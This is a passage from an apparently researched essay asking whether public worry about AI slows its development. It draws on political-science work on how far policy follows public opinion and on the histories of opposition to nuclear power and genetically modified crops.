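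One reply to Ding is that advanced AI, unlike electricity, may speed up its own development. A model that does much of the work of AI research could help its owner build the next model sooner. The inventor's small lead might then grow before others had time to put the older version into wide use. American investors are partly betting on something like this. According to CSIS, they expect frontier AI to bring transformative gains in productivity soon. Klaassen and McDonald themselves acknowledge that small differences in performance may be decisive in some military uses.

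The reply works only if rivals can't quickly copy the leader or catch up. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, although private investment in the US had been 23 times China's the year before. The investment figures leave out state funding, which is important in China. An early lead had not become a large one by then. If one does later, worry that affects a few leading developers will matter much more than worry that keeps millions of people from using chatbots.

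### Researchers and students

A worried public might also slow development by discouraging people from working on AI. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States each year has fallen by 89% since 2017. It fell by 80% in the last year alone, which implies that it had already fallen by about 45% before then.

Public worry doesn't explain that timing very well. American concern about AI jumped in 2023, well before the steepest fall in arrivals, and researchers abroad have little reason to choose a country by its opinion polls. Immigration rules, research funding and better jobs elsewhere are more direct possible causes. Despite the drop in arrivals, the United States still has by far the most AI researchers and developers of any country.

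Some students may avoid computer science because they expect AI to do the work that new programmers do now, even if they have no objection to AI itself. In a survey that Stanford HAI cites, 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and only 5% expected more. Employment figures did not yet justify that fear for software developers as a whole. According to Microsoft, the number of developers working in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and in March 2026 it was about 4% higher than a year earlier. There could still be a shortage of jobs for beginners, which would matter more to a student choosing a degree.

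## When do governments act on what the public thinks?

Comparing whole countries reveals little about whether worry slows AI. Another approach is to study one part of the process, how much government policy changes when public opinion does. Political scientists call this responsiveness. Most of their research concerns the United States and issues such as taxes, defence and welfare. Policy and opinion tend to change together, but researchers disagree about how often opinion causes the policy change and whose opinion influences policy.

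### How often policy follows opinion

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Unrelated changes would match about half the time by chance, so the relationship is real but loose. It was strongest when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient.

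Page and Shapiro also found that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against concluding that American government is responsive in general. Policy could also match opinion if a third group, such as the wealthy or business lobbies, decided the policy and happened to agree with the public.

### Whose opinion counts?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tried to separate these influences. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether Americans favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with a median income and among people at the 90th percentile, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also counted how many powerful interest groups were for and against it. Then they checked whether the change happened within four years.

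They first tested each influence separately, then put all three into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other two constant. A coefficient near zero means a group's support made almost no difference to whether a proposal succeeded.

| Whose preferences | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
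| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

With the preferences of the affluent and interest groups held constant, a proposal had roughly a 30% chance of being adopted whether few or many average citizens supported it. With the preferences of average citizens and interest groups held constant instead, its chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. They often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too.

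Several researchers have since reanalysed the same data, and they mainly object that the two income groups agree too often for anyone to tell their influence apart. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of both groups were on the same side of 89.6% of the proposals. They disagreed on only 185, of which the affluent won 53% and the middle 47%. The affluent did have an advantage when they wanted something new. Proposals that only they favoured passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only the middle favoured.

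Bashir (2015) tested the regression on artificial data in which average citizens had substantial influence (a true coefficient of about 0.4) and the two groups' preferences were as similar as in the real data. In more than a fifth of his trials, the regression still estimated that average citizens had essentially no influence. The near-zero result is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

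Gilens defended the finding in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a reply to Peter Enns, another critic. He argued that it is not enough for the middle class to get its way by happening to agree with the rich, and calculated that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns (2015) answered that this figure came from about 5% of the proposals. Treating the middle class equally on those proposals would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

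*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) goes further. Much of Gilens's other work looks only at proposals on which support among the rich and the poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns splits these into proposals that the poor liked more than the rich did and proposals that they liked less. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor were more likely to succeed. But the proposals that the poor liked less succeeded more often overall, so the relationship almost vanished when Gilens combined the two sets, an example of Simpson's paradox. Enns also finds that the regression with all three influences depends heavily on a correction for survey error that nobody can check.

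Enns thinks the data cannot settle which income group politicians listen to. When he treats the public as a whole, public support and business support both predict a policy's success, and the difference between their effects is not statistically significant. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) studied 49 Senate votes and concluded that other researchers had overstated the influence of the affluent.

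For AI, the dispute about income probably matters less than two findings that the critics don't overturn. Organised groups have a substantial effect in Enns's analysis as well as in Gilens and Page's, and AI companies are well organised. The American system is also biased towards the status quo. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. By Bashir's count, even the affluent got only 52% of the changes that at least 80% of them favoured.

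This bias can work against people who want AI to slow down when they ask for a new legal limit on training, because most requests for change fail. It can help them when they ask a council to refuse a building permit, because a refusal keeps things as they are.

### The public as a thermostat

Responsiveness also works in the other direction, because people notice what governments do and adjust what they ask for. The political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka compare the public to a thermostat. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops once the room has warmed up. In their model:

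R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R, the public's relative preference, is how much more policy it wants. If R is negative, the public wants less.

Suppose that we could measure the strictness of AI regulation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Situation | P* | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rules | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| A moderate law passes | 60 | 45 | 15 |
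| A strict law follows | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| A serious AI accident happens | 80 | 70 | 10 |

The moderate law cuts the demand for more regulation from 40 to 15, although nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be. After the strict law, people want deregulation. The accident changes how strict they think the rules should be, and they start asking for more regulation again.

The model implies that a modest law, such as one that requires companies to publish safety plans, might satisfy much of the demand for regulation without delaying any AI model. That would disappoint people who hope public worry will slow AI, but it could lead people who fear a backlash to support modest rules early.

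Polls are also hard to compare between countries because they usually ask whether the government should do more or less, or whether something is moving too fast. These questions measure how much people want policy to change (R). Two publics that want the same level of regulation (P*) will answer differently if one government already regulates more. This may explain part of the difference between China and the United States. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese and American respondents agreed about equally that AI requires regulation, but the Chinese state already had more control over the technology. If Chinese people feel that AI is already under control, they have less reason to demand action. The survey did not test this explanation.

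American defence spending gives some of the best evidence for the model. Wlezien found that presidents' budget requests followed public opinion over time, and that Congress then moved them closer to what the public wanted. In the Niskanen Center podcast episode *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Soroka and Wlezien explain that people learn about such changes from television and newspapers. The public as a whole responds, including people who don't follow politics closely.

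Public opinion responds less to policy on issues that the news rarely covers, because people can't react to a policy they haven't heard of. In federal systems, people also find it harder to tell which level of government has acted. If several American states regulate AI, people may demand less from Congress even though federal law hasn't changed.

### Salience and intensity

Salience matters because each voter has one vote to cover the economy, immigration, health care and everything else, so most issues hardly affect how people vote. This may be why Page and Shapiro found that opinion and policy matched more closely on salient issues.

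Business tends to prevail on issues that few voters follow. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on corporate takeovers in several rich countries, a technical subject that is rarely in the news. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians relied on their expertise and had nothing to gain from voters by opposing them. Once the public starts paying attention to an issue, politicians have a reason to defy business, and managers' expertise gives them less influence. Much of AI policy, such as how to define a dangerous model or who may audit one, is at least as technical as takeover law.

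Large groups also have trouble organising. The economist Mancur Olson argued that when a benefit goes to everyone, each person is tempted to let others do the work. Slower AI development would be such a benefit for the people who want it. But a company that stands to lose billions of dollars from a law can hire lobbyists by itself.

An intense minority can therefore outweigh a mild majority. For example, if 640,000 of a state's million voters think AI is developing too fast, but only 1% of them would change their vote over it, the issue shifts 6,400 votes. If 50,000 other voters work for AI companies or have invested in them, and 20% of them would change their vote, that shifts 10,000, so a politician who cares only about winning votes will side with the smaller group.

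Strong feeling can also help opponents of AI. Most people in a town of 20,000 may mildly welcome the tax revenue from a data centre, but a few hundred neighbours who oppose it and vote on that issue alone could still decide a close council election.

People can show how much they care about an issue by protesting. Giugni and Yamasaki's *The Policy Impact of Social Movements* (2009) studied environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995. Protest changed policy mainly when the protesters also had powerful political allies, favourable public opinion or both. This fits Herbert Kitschelt's earlier argument, based on a comparison of anti-nuclear movements, that a country's political institutions shape what protest can achieve.

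The movement's target also mattered. In Giugni and Yamasaki's data, environmental policy changed after three of the four periods of high protest and none of the five periods of low protest. Military policy changed after only one of six periods of high peace protest, but after five of seven quieter ones. These numbers are too small to prove much, and the end of the Cold War may account for some of the later changes in military policy. Giugni and Yamasaki expected peace movements to struggle most, because defence is a core interest of the state and foreign pressures leave governments less room to give way. Frontier AI increasingly resembles defence in both respects, so governments may be much less willing to compromise with a movement against it than with one against local pollution.

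### Responsiveness without elections

Authoritarian governments also pay attention to public opinion, as Enns notes. Their officials fear unrest rather than losing an election, and local officials also fear their superiors.

The best-known test in China is a field experiment that Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu published in 2016. They sent online requests for help with welfare benefits to more than 2,000 county governments, and about a third replied. Counties were more likely to reply if the writer threatened to organise a protest or complain to higher officials. Writers who described themselves as loyal members of the Communist Party were no more likely to get a reply.

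Street protest has sometimes stopped a particular project. In 2007, thousands of people in the Chinese city of Xiamen marched against a planned factory for paraxylene, a chemical used in making plastics. The authorities gave way, but the factory was built in another city in the same province.

This responsiveness has clear limits. Answering a request for benefits is a much smaller step than changing national policy, and a county official can back down over a factory without challenging any goal of the central government. The state also makes it hard for people with the same complaint to find each other. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead to collective action.

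Chinese opinion could plausibly affect where a noisy or polluting data centre is built, or how a city handles driverless taxis that threaten drivers' jobs. It is much less likely to affect whether China trains frontier models, which its leaders treat as a national priority. If Chinese people became as worried about AI as Americans are, that alone would probably not slow frontier development much, and their present enthusiasm may not be speeding it up much either.

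### When most people worry but few vote on it

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but few treat it as a leading issue. Research on how governments respond to public opinion predicts that this kind of worry will produce many proposals but few costly national limits. It also predicts that the laws that pass will mostly be ones companies can accept, partly because companies will help write the details.

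Opponents should do better where they are defending the status quo and the harm is concentrated, as when a project needs a local permit. They should also do better if AI becomes more salient. Most people already think that development is too fast, so after a disaster or a wave of layoffs, politicians could change policy quickly without waiting for opinion to shift. If the thermostat model is right, though, the first law to pass would weaken demand for the next.

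The prediction would be wrong, and salience would matter less than this research suggests, if Congress passed a binding limit on frontier training over the industry's objections while voters still ranked AI near the bottom of their concerns. A limit the leading developers had asked for would be weaker evidence against it, because it could reflect their influence rather than the public's.

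## Did public opposition stop nuclear power?

Public opposition stopped nuclear power in several countries that had few reactors or none. In countries with large programmes, opposition mostly delayed or shrank them, and its effect is hard to separate from that of rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand.

Nuclear power is one of the better tests of whether public worry slows a technology, because many rich countries planned reactors at about the same time and then built very different numbers of them. It is also fairly easy to slow, since a reactor takes years to build and earns nothing until it runs, while interest on the loans accumulates. Financing accounts for about 17% of the capital cost even under ideal conditions, according to *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson, 2022). Opponents can therefore make a plant more expensive by delaying it, even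 if they never win a ban.

### Open and closed states

Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States. Very similar alliances of companies and officials supported nuclear power in all four countries in the early years, so he looked to political institutions to explain why the movements had different results. He compared how easily new groups could bring their demands into parties, parliament and government agencies, and how well each state could carry out the policies it adopted.

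Openness and capacity affect each other. As Kitschelt explained in *Institucionalni pogoji za inovacije na področju energetske politike*, a Slovene translation of part of his 1983 book on energy policy, groups that lose when a government makes a policy try again when officials carry it out. They have a better chance where regions, agencies and commissions share authority. A government that ignores opponents during planning may therefore face more opposition during construction.

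The table shows how Kitschelt classified the four states and what became of their programmes. The French and German figures come from Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995). The American figure comes from a 2011 essay by Koomey and Hultman on the decline of the US nuclear industry.

| Country | Open to challengers? | Able to carry out policy? | What happened |
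|---|---|---|---|
| France | Closed | Strong | Planned a 68% nuclear share of electricity in 1974, reached 70% by 1988 |
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Finished twelve reactors and promised to close them by 2010 |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Planned 47% in 1974, reached 34% by 1988 |
| United States | Open | Weak | Utilities cancelled more than half of the reactors they had ordered |

France built its reactors despite widespread protest. Dorothy Nelkin reported in Resources in 1981 that after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, more than 75% of French respondents thought that a similar accident could happen in France and that nobody would tell them the truth about it. Even so, 45% wanted the programme to continue and 37% opposed it. The courts, parties and local governments gave opponents no way to change policy. The movement did win at Plogoff in Brittany, where a new Socialist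 government cancelled a plant in 1981. But the national programme shrank only slightly, and mainly because France expected to have too much electricity.

West German opponents had little influence on the federal government but could use the courts and the states. Courts effectively imposed a moratorium until the government solved the problem of nuclear waste. In 1979 more than 50,000 people demonstrated against a waste and reprocessing plant at Gorleben, and the prime minister of Lower Saxony decided he could not go ahead with it. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to license a new type of reactor at Kalkar.

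The courts mostly delayed nuclear plants. In 1986 Kitschelt found no case in West Germany or the United States in which an appeal court had permanently revoked a nuclear licence. But in 1988 a German court annulled the first licence of the Mülheim-Kärlich plant, which never ran again.

Kitschelt's framework explains the contrast between France and West Germany better than energy needs do. France, West Germany and Sweden all imported most of their energy, so they had a similar reason to want reactors. But the framework sorts four countries by two yes-or-no questions, which leaves each country alone in its category, so the comparison can't show whether other open or closed states would behave the same way.

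The classification is also disputable. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb scored countries on six features, including federalism, referendums and the strength of judicial review. Sweden scored as relatively closed and Germany as one of the most open, the reverse of Kitschelt's judgement.

The French nuclear industry was also organised differently from the American one. One company supplied France's reactors and one state-owned utility bought them, so France could build the same design repeatedly. In the United States, four suppliers sold reactors that about 20 engineering firms then customised for different utilities. Benson cites research suggesting that French standardisation limited costs and delays. With the same industry, France might still have built quickly even if its state had been more open.

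Sylvain Brouard and Isabelle Guinaudeau argued in 2015 that party and coalition strategy, and not only strong institutions, helped to keep French policy pro-nuclear. The Socialist Party's history fits their argument. The party supported the anti-nuclear movement in opposition, but it took office in 1981 with the pro-nuclear Communists as allies and continued the nuclear programme almost unchanged. Later Socialist governments needed the Greens' support. One closed the Superphénix reactor in the late 1990s, and another promised to cut the nuclear share of electricity from about 75% to 50% by 2025. When parliament abandoned that target in 2023, France had closed only two reactors since the promise, both at Fessenheim.

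### Did opinion come first?

If public opinion determined how many reactors a country built, the countries with the most hostile publics in the 1970s should have built the smallest share of the reactors they planned. Koopmans and Duyvendak collected figures for eight countries. Net opposition is the percentage of people who thought the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who thought it worthwhile. The Swiss figures are the margins in two referendums, in 1979 and 1990.

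| Country | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 | Nuclear share planned in 1974 | Nuclear share in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 50% | 66% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 44% | 37% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 47% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 43% | 19% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 43% | 5% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 43% | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 23% | 0% |

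Public opposition in 1978 did not predict how much of its nuclear plan each country went on to build. The correlation was about 0.28, so the more hostile countries built a slightly larger share of their plans, though with only eight countries this could easily be chance. By 1987, publics had become most hostile in the countries that had built the smallest share of their plans, with a statistically significant correlation of about −0.81.

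Koopmans and Duyvendak concluded that public opinion had followed the anti-nuclear movements' successes and failures. People who saw no chance of stopping nuclear power came to accept it. People took a halt in construction as proof that something was wrong with the technology.

The argument is plausible for France, where opposition was strong in the 1970s and faded after the Socialists kept the programme. It is weaker for Italy, because Chernobyl happened between the two surveys. Italians turned against nuclear power after the accident and voted against it in November 1987, and the country then closed its remaining plants. But Italy had already fallen far behind its plan by the time opinion turned. The British cuts are weak evidence either way about public opposition, since they came mostly from problems inside the nuclear industry.

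Kolb pointed out that the 1974 plans are also a poor baseline, because several governments expanded their plans after the oil crisis. Belgium built about as much as was forecast in 1977 and 1982, although it appears to have greatly exceeded its 1974 plan.

Kolb instead counted the planned reactors that 18 countries had cancelled or shut down by the time of the Chernobyl accident, leaving out those that closed for purely technical or economic reasons. Disagreement among politicians correlated most strongly with the share of reactors lost, followed by hostile public opinion. The strength of the protest movement did not correlate significantly with that share.

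Four of the 18 countries (Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway) had not yet introduced nuclear power when the protests began, and all four gave up the idea. They had spent little, so they had little to lose by stopping. When Kolb left them out of the analysis, public opinion still mattered, but less, and the openness of political institutions became significant. Opponents of an established programme seem to need open institutions through which they can obstruct it, whereas a government that has not started one may decide the conflict isn't worth it.

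Kolb's results are better evidence than the eight-country comparison that public opinion mattered. But politicians' disagreements and public hostility tended to occur together, and we can't tell from his figures whether voters divided the parties or the parties alarmed the voters.

The reaction to Chernobyl shows how much politics affected what people feared. In the German town of Kehl, authorities forbade children to play on the grass, while across the Rhine in Strasbourg, French officials said that lettuces very similar to Kehl's were harmless. Protest surged in West Germany but barely increased in France. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people in West Germany had demonstrated against a planned reprocessing plant.

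Protest did not increase in the Netherlands either, but for a different reason. An election was close, and the government quickly postponed its decision on two new plants, which left opponents with little to protest. This concession would not show up in a count of demonstrations.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Nearby residents received, on average, less radiation from the accident than people normally receive in two days, but it frightened the country and led to stricter regulation. American utilities did not start building another reactor for about 30 years, so people often blame the accident for the decline of the industry.

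In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) tried to estimate how many reactors the United States would have had without the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose nuclear growth resembled America's before 1979. They took the mix's later growth as what would have happened in the United States without the accident, and concluded that the country could have had 200 more reactors today. They also note that utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.

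Hultman and Koomey (2013) argue in *Three Mile Island* that the nuclear industry was already in serious trouble before the 1979 accident. Of the reactors that American utilities cancelled between 1960 and 2010, 40% were cancelled before the accident. The accident could therefore have caused at most 60% of the cancellations, and probably fewer, because the industry's earlier problems persisted.

Their 2011 essay describes those problems. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year before the early 1970s to about 3% by the end of the decade. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more generating capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30–41% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980. A 1978 law opened the way for independent companies to sell power, which made it riskier to spend a decade on one large plant. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor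 they had ordered after 1973, and the last order came in 1978, the year before the accident.

Poberejsky and Gex's method attributes to the accident anything that set the United States apart from the comparison countries after 1979, including America's surplus of power plants and its new electricity market. Their estimate of 200 missing reactors is probably much too high, because utilities with a third more capacity than they needed had little reason to order more reactors.

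The 32 abandoned building sites are stronger evidence that the accident mattered. Utilities had kept paying for those reactors through most of the 1970s, and the rules that followed the accident made them more expensive to finish. Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident raised costs and delayed plants already under construction. The accident probably helped end some of these projects but had a much smaller effect on new orders, which had already almost stopped.

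Even that had causes besides public opinion. Regulators would have demanded some changes anyway, and investors had just seen a utility lose an expensive plant in a few hours.

International evidence also suggests that Three Mile Island affected reactor construction less than people often assume. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) examines the reactor capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, but Three Mile Island did not. Chernobyl's effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. Countries that were already building reactors tended to continue, and those that used more energy built more.

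Her results do not rule out a large effect within the United States, because a worldwide average could hide it. Interest rates had no significant effect in her data either, but American utilities were often private companies that had to borrow at market rates, so high rates may have hurt them more than state-owned utilities elsewhere. Matthew Fuhrmann found that both accidents reduced construction. The evidence that Chernobyl reduced construction is therefore fairly strong, while the evidence for a worldwide effect of Three Mile Island is mixed.

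### Eight months

The most visible effect of public opposition is cancellations, but opposition might also slow construction. Benson examined whether reactors take longer to build in countries where regional and local governments have more power. People near a plant bear most of its risks, while the benefits spread across the country, so strong local governments might be more inclined to obstruct construction.

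Earlier studies compared countries with little data on the design of their reactors, so slow construction might only have been due to more complicated designs. Benson collected data on features such as the temperature and pressure of the coolant, the size of the reactor vessel and the structure that contains it. He then compared lead times, the time from the start of construction to commercial operation, while holding these features constant.

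Lead times were about 9.5% longer in countries that were one standard deviation more politically decentralised, or about eight months longer for a typical one-gigawatt reactor. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average country and a clearly decentralised one. Decentralised countries had not chosen designs expected to take longer.

But in Benson's strictest test, which compared only reactors of the same model, he no longer found a reliable association. Design differences that he could not measure, particularly in safety systems, may have caused the original result. Or the test may have been too demanding, because many models exist in only one country or a few similar ones, which leaves few useful comparisons.

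Another limitation is that decentralisation measures how many chances opponents have to interfere, not how many people want to. Lead times are also counted only for completed reactors and only from the start of construction, so the study misses plants that opponents stopped altogether and years of argument over a site before construction.

If the eight-month delay is real, it would be expensive but would rarely stop a project by itself. On $5 billion borrowed at 8%, it would add about $270 million in interest.

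Centralised government doesn't guarantee that reactors get built quickly. Japan, South Korea, mainland China and Taiwan all built faster than the size and design of their reactors would predict. But France has one of the most centralised governments in Europe, and its Flamanville 3 reactor, which began construction in 2007, didn't supply electricity to the grid until December 2024, about 12 years late. Faulty welds and other engineering problems caused much of the delay, and the French government supported the project throughout.

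### When voters decided

Referendums provide the clearest cases of the public stopping nuclear power. In November 1978, Austrians voted by a margin of about one percentage point against starting up a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. Some conservatives probably voted against it to embarrass the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had staked his reputation on it, so even this result was not purely a judgement on nuclear power. Austria also had no national nuclear industry, as Nelkin noted, so it could give up the technology more easily than France or West Germany.

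Sweden held its referendum on nuclear power in March 1980. The Social Democrats had lost power in 1976 after the Centre Party campaigned against nuclear energy. When the accident at Three Mile Island hardened opinion against nuclear power, the Social Democrats wanted a referendum to keep the issue out of the next election. Daniel Nohrstedt, whose research Csereklyei summarises, found that Sweden would not have held the vote without the accident, and that short-term party interests drove the decision.

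Swedes chose between three options, all of which promised to end nuclear power eventually. The winning option, with about 39% of the vote, allowed the country to complete and use twelve reactors first. Only six were running at the time, so the vote to phase out nuclear power first led to a doubling in the number of reactors. Parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing them all.

Sweden did not keep to its plan to close its last reactor by 2010. The government did not speed up the closures after Chernobyl, despite immense public pressure. The first reactor to close for political reasons shut down in 1999, and the second in 2005. In 2010, parliament voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones. Owners closed four more by the end of 2020, largely because low electricity prices and a tax on nuclear capacity had made them unprofitable. Six of the twelve reactors still run, and the present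 government wants to build more.

Italians voted in referendums on nuclear power in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl. The questions covered technical matters: who could approve sites, payments to towns that accepted plants, and Italian involvement in reactors abroad. Large majorities voted against the industry on every question, and governments treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power. Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990.

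A later Italian government planned to build nuclear plants again, but in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster, about 94% of voters rejected the plan. Construction had not begun, so it is hard to estimate how much delay the vote caused. The plan relied on the same type of reactor as Flamanville 3, and the Italian plants might have been finished just as late.

The Swiss have voted on nuclear power repeatedly. In 1979 they narrowly rejected a proposal to give local authorities a veto over new plants. In 1990, after Chernobyl, they approved a ten-year moratorium on building, and in 2017 they banned new plants but let existing ones keep running. Across these countries, voters have been more willing to block new reactors than to shut down working ones, though Italy is the main exception.

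Germany abandoned nuclear power without a referendum. A government that included the Greens agreed in 2000 to phase it out, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. As Poberejsky and Gex recount, Merkel suspended the extension three days after the Fukushima accident began and committed within three months to closing every reactor by 2022. No new evidence had emerged that German reactors were less safe than before. But when she suspended the extension, an election was less than a month away in Baden-Württemberg, a state her party had governed for almost six decades. The Greens won control of it anyway. The German phase-out is probably the strongest case of public opinion ending a large nuclear programme, since the plants worked, were already paid for and would otherwise have run well into the 2030s.

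### Protest in China

Chinese protesters have also stopped nuclear facilities, though not power stations. In July 2013 hundreds of people marched in Jiangmen, in the southern province of Guangdong, against a planned uranium-processing plant worth 37 billion yuan (about $6 billion). The city first offered to extend the public consultation, then cancelled the project the day after the march. In August 2016, after several days of protest, the eastern city of Lianyungang suspended work on a possible site for a plant to reprocess nuclear fuel.

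Local officials in Jiangmen gave in to public opposition and cancelled a plant that would have made fuel for nuclear reactors, but they did not question national policy. The same had happened with the chemical factory in Xiamen. China started more reactors in the following decade than any other country, and losing the Jiangmen plant did not noticeably delay them.

### When opinion warms

If hostile opinion slows nuclear power, friendlier opinion should eventually speed it up. Attitudes have warmed in several countries since the early 2010s, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices in 2022. Governments have often then adopted more favorable policies, but very little new capacity has followed.

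In Germany, public opinion shifted too late to save the last reactors. When the final three closed in April 2023, 59% of Germans told the pollster Infratest dimap that the phase-out was wrong, and 34% that it was right. The government had kept the reactors open for a few extra months but closed them anyway. Their owners have since been dismantling them and have shown no interest in restarting them, so bringing them back would now take much more than a change of policy.

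Belgium decided in 2003 to phase out nuclear power, which supplied about half of its electricity. As public opposition softened, the government agreed to run two of the country's seven reactors for ten more years, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by a large majority. By the end of that year, however, the other five reactors had closed.

Polls in the 2020s have found Italians much more evenly divided on nuclear power than the 2011 referendum suggested. In 2025 the government approved a bill to allow new kinds of reactor, but Italy still had no plant under construction in late 2026.

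In Taiwan, a 2025 referendum to restart a nuclear plant failed even though most people who voted supported it, because the rules favor existing policy. Mass protests in 2014 had led the government to halt work on a nearly finished plant at Lungmen, and a later government promised to end nuclear power by 2025. The last reactor, at Maanshan, closed in May 2025. Three months later, about 4.3 million people voted to restart it if regulators judged it safe, and only 1.5 million voted against. But the proposal needed the support of a quarter of all eligible voters, about 5 million people.

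In the United States, Gallup found that support for nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, then recovered to 61% by 2025. Construction did not rise and fall with support. Work on two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which regulators had approved in 2012, continued while support was at its lowest. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, roughly twice the original estimate. In South Carolina, the owners of two reactors of the same design abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, because costs had risen sharply and the supplier, Westinghouse, had gone bankrupt.

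Since then American companies have found it easier to revive old reactors than to build new ones. In 2024 the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island agreed to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centres. That reactor was shut down for refuelling at the time of the accident at the other one, and it did not restart until 1985. It ran until 2019, when it closed because it was losing money.

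## Did public opposition stop genetically modified crops?

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species. Most on the market either survive a weedkiller that would otherwise kill them or produce a protein that poisons certain insects. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996 and now use them for nearly all their maize, soya and cotton. Farmers in most of the European Union (EU) still grow none.

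Public opposition is probably the main reason for the European halt, and it also drove away much of the research. Europeans still use GM crops, though, by feeding their livestock millions of tonnes of imported GM soya every year. Many Americans also distrusted GM food, so distrust alone can't explain why Europe and the United States differed.

### Falling support

*Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) tracks support for GM food across four rounds of the EU's Eurobarometer survey. The table shows support among people with clear and consistent views, about half of the respondents in 2005. Across the whole EU sample that year, only 27% thought GM food should be encouraged.

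| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | Declared a halt in June 1999? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 80% | 70% | 74% | 74% | No |
| Netherlands | 78% | 75% | 65% | 48% | No |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 47% | 63% | 48% | No |
| Italy | 61% | 49% | 40% | 54% | Yes |
| Germany | 56% | 49% | 48% | 30% | No |
| Luxembourg | 56% | 30% | 35% | 20% | Yes |
| France | 54% | 35% | 30% | 29% | Yes |
| Greece | 49% | 19% | 24% | 12% | Yes |
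| Denmark | 43% | 35% | 45% | 42% | Yes |
| Austria | 31% | 30% | 47% | 25% | No |

Several events in the late 1990s damaged confidence. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"), after years of insisting that beef was safe. The first American GM soya reached European ports that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming.

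Public support for GM crops tended to be lower in countries whose governments later blocked them. In 1996 support averaged 53% in the five countries that declared a halt in 1999, and 65% in the other ten EU members. By late 1999 the averages had fallen to 34% and 54%. The second survey took place after the declaration, so the governments' statements may have helped widen the gap. The pattern is also inconsistent, because Austria and Sweden had the lowest support in 1996 but did not sign the declaration. Austria had, however, already banned one type of GM maize on its own.

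### Supermarkets

In February 1996 the British supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway started selling paste made from GM tomatoes. The cans were clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary paste and sold well. By 1999 both chains had stopped selling it.

The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. Early in 1999 British newspapers campaigned against GM food after a scientist said that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. In March Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer joined Carrefour and several other European chains in a search for GM-free suppliers. Within weeks Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé had also promised to drop GM ingredients.

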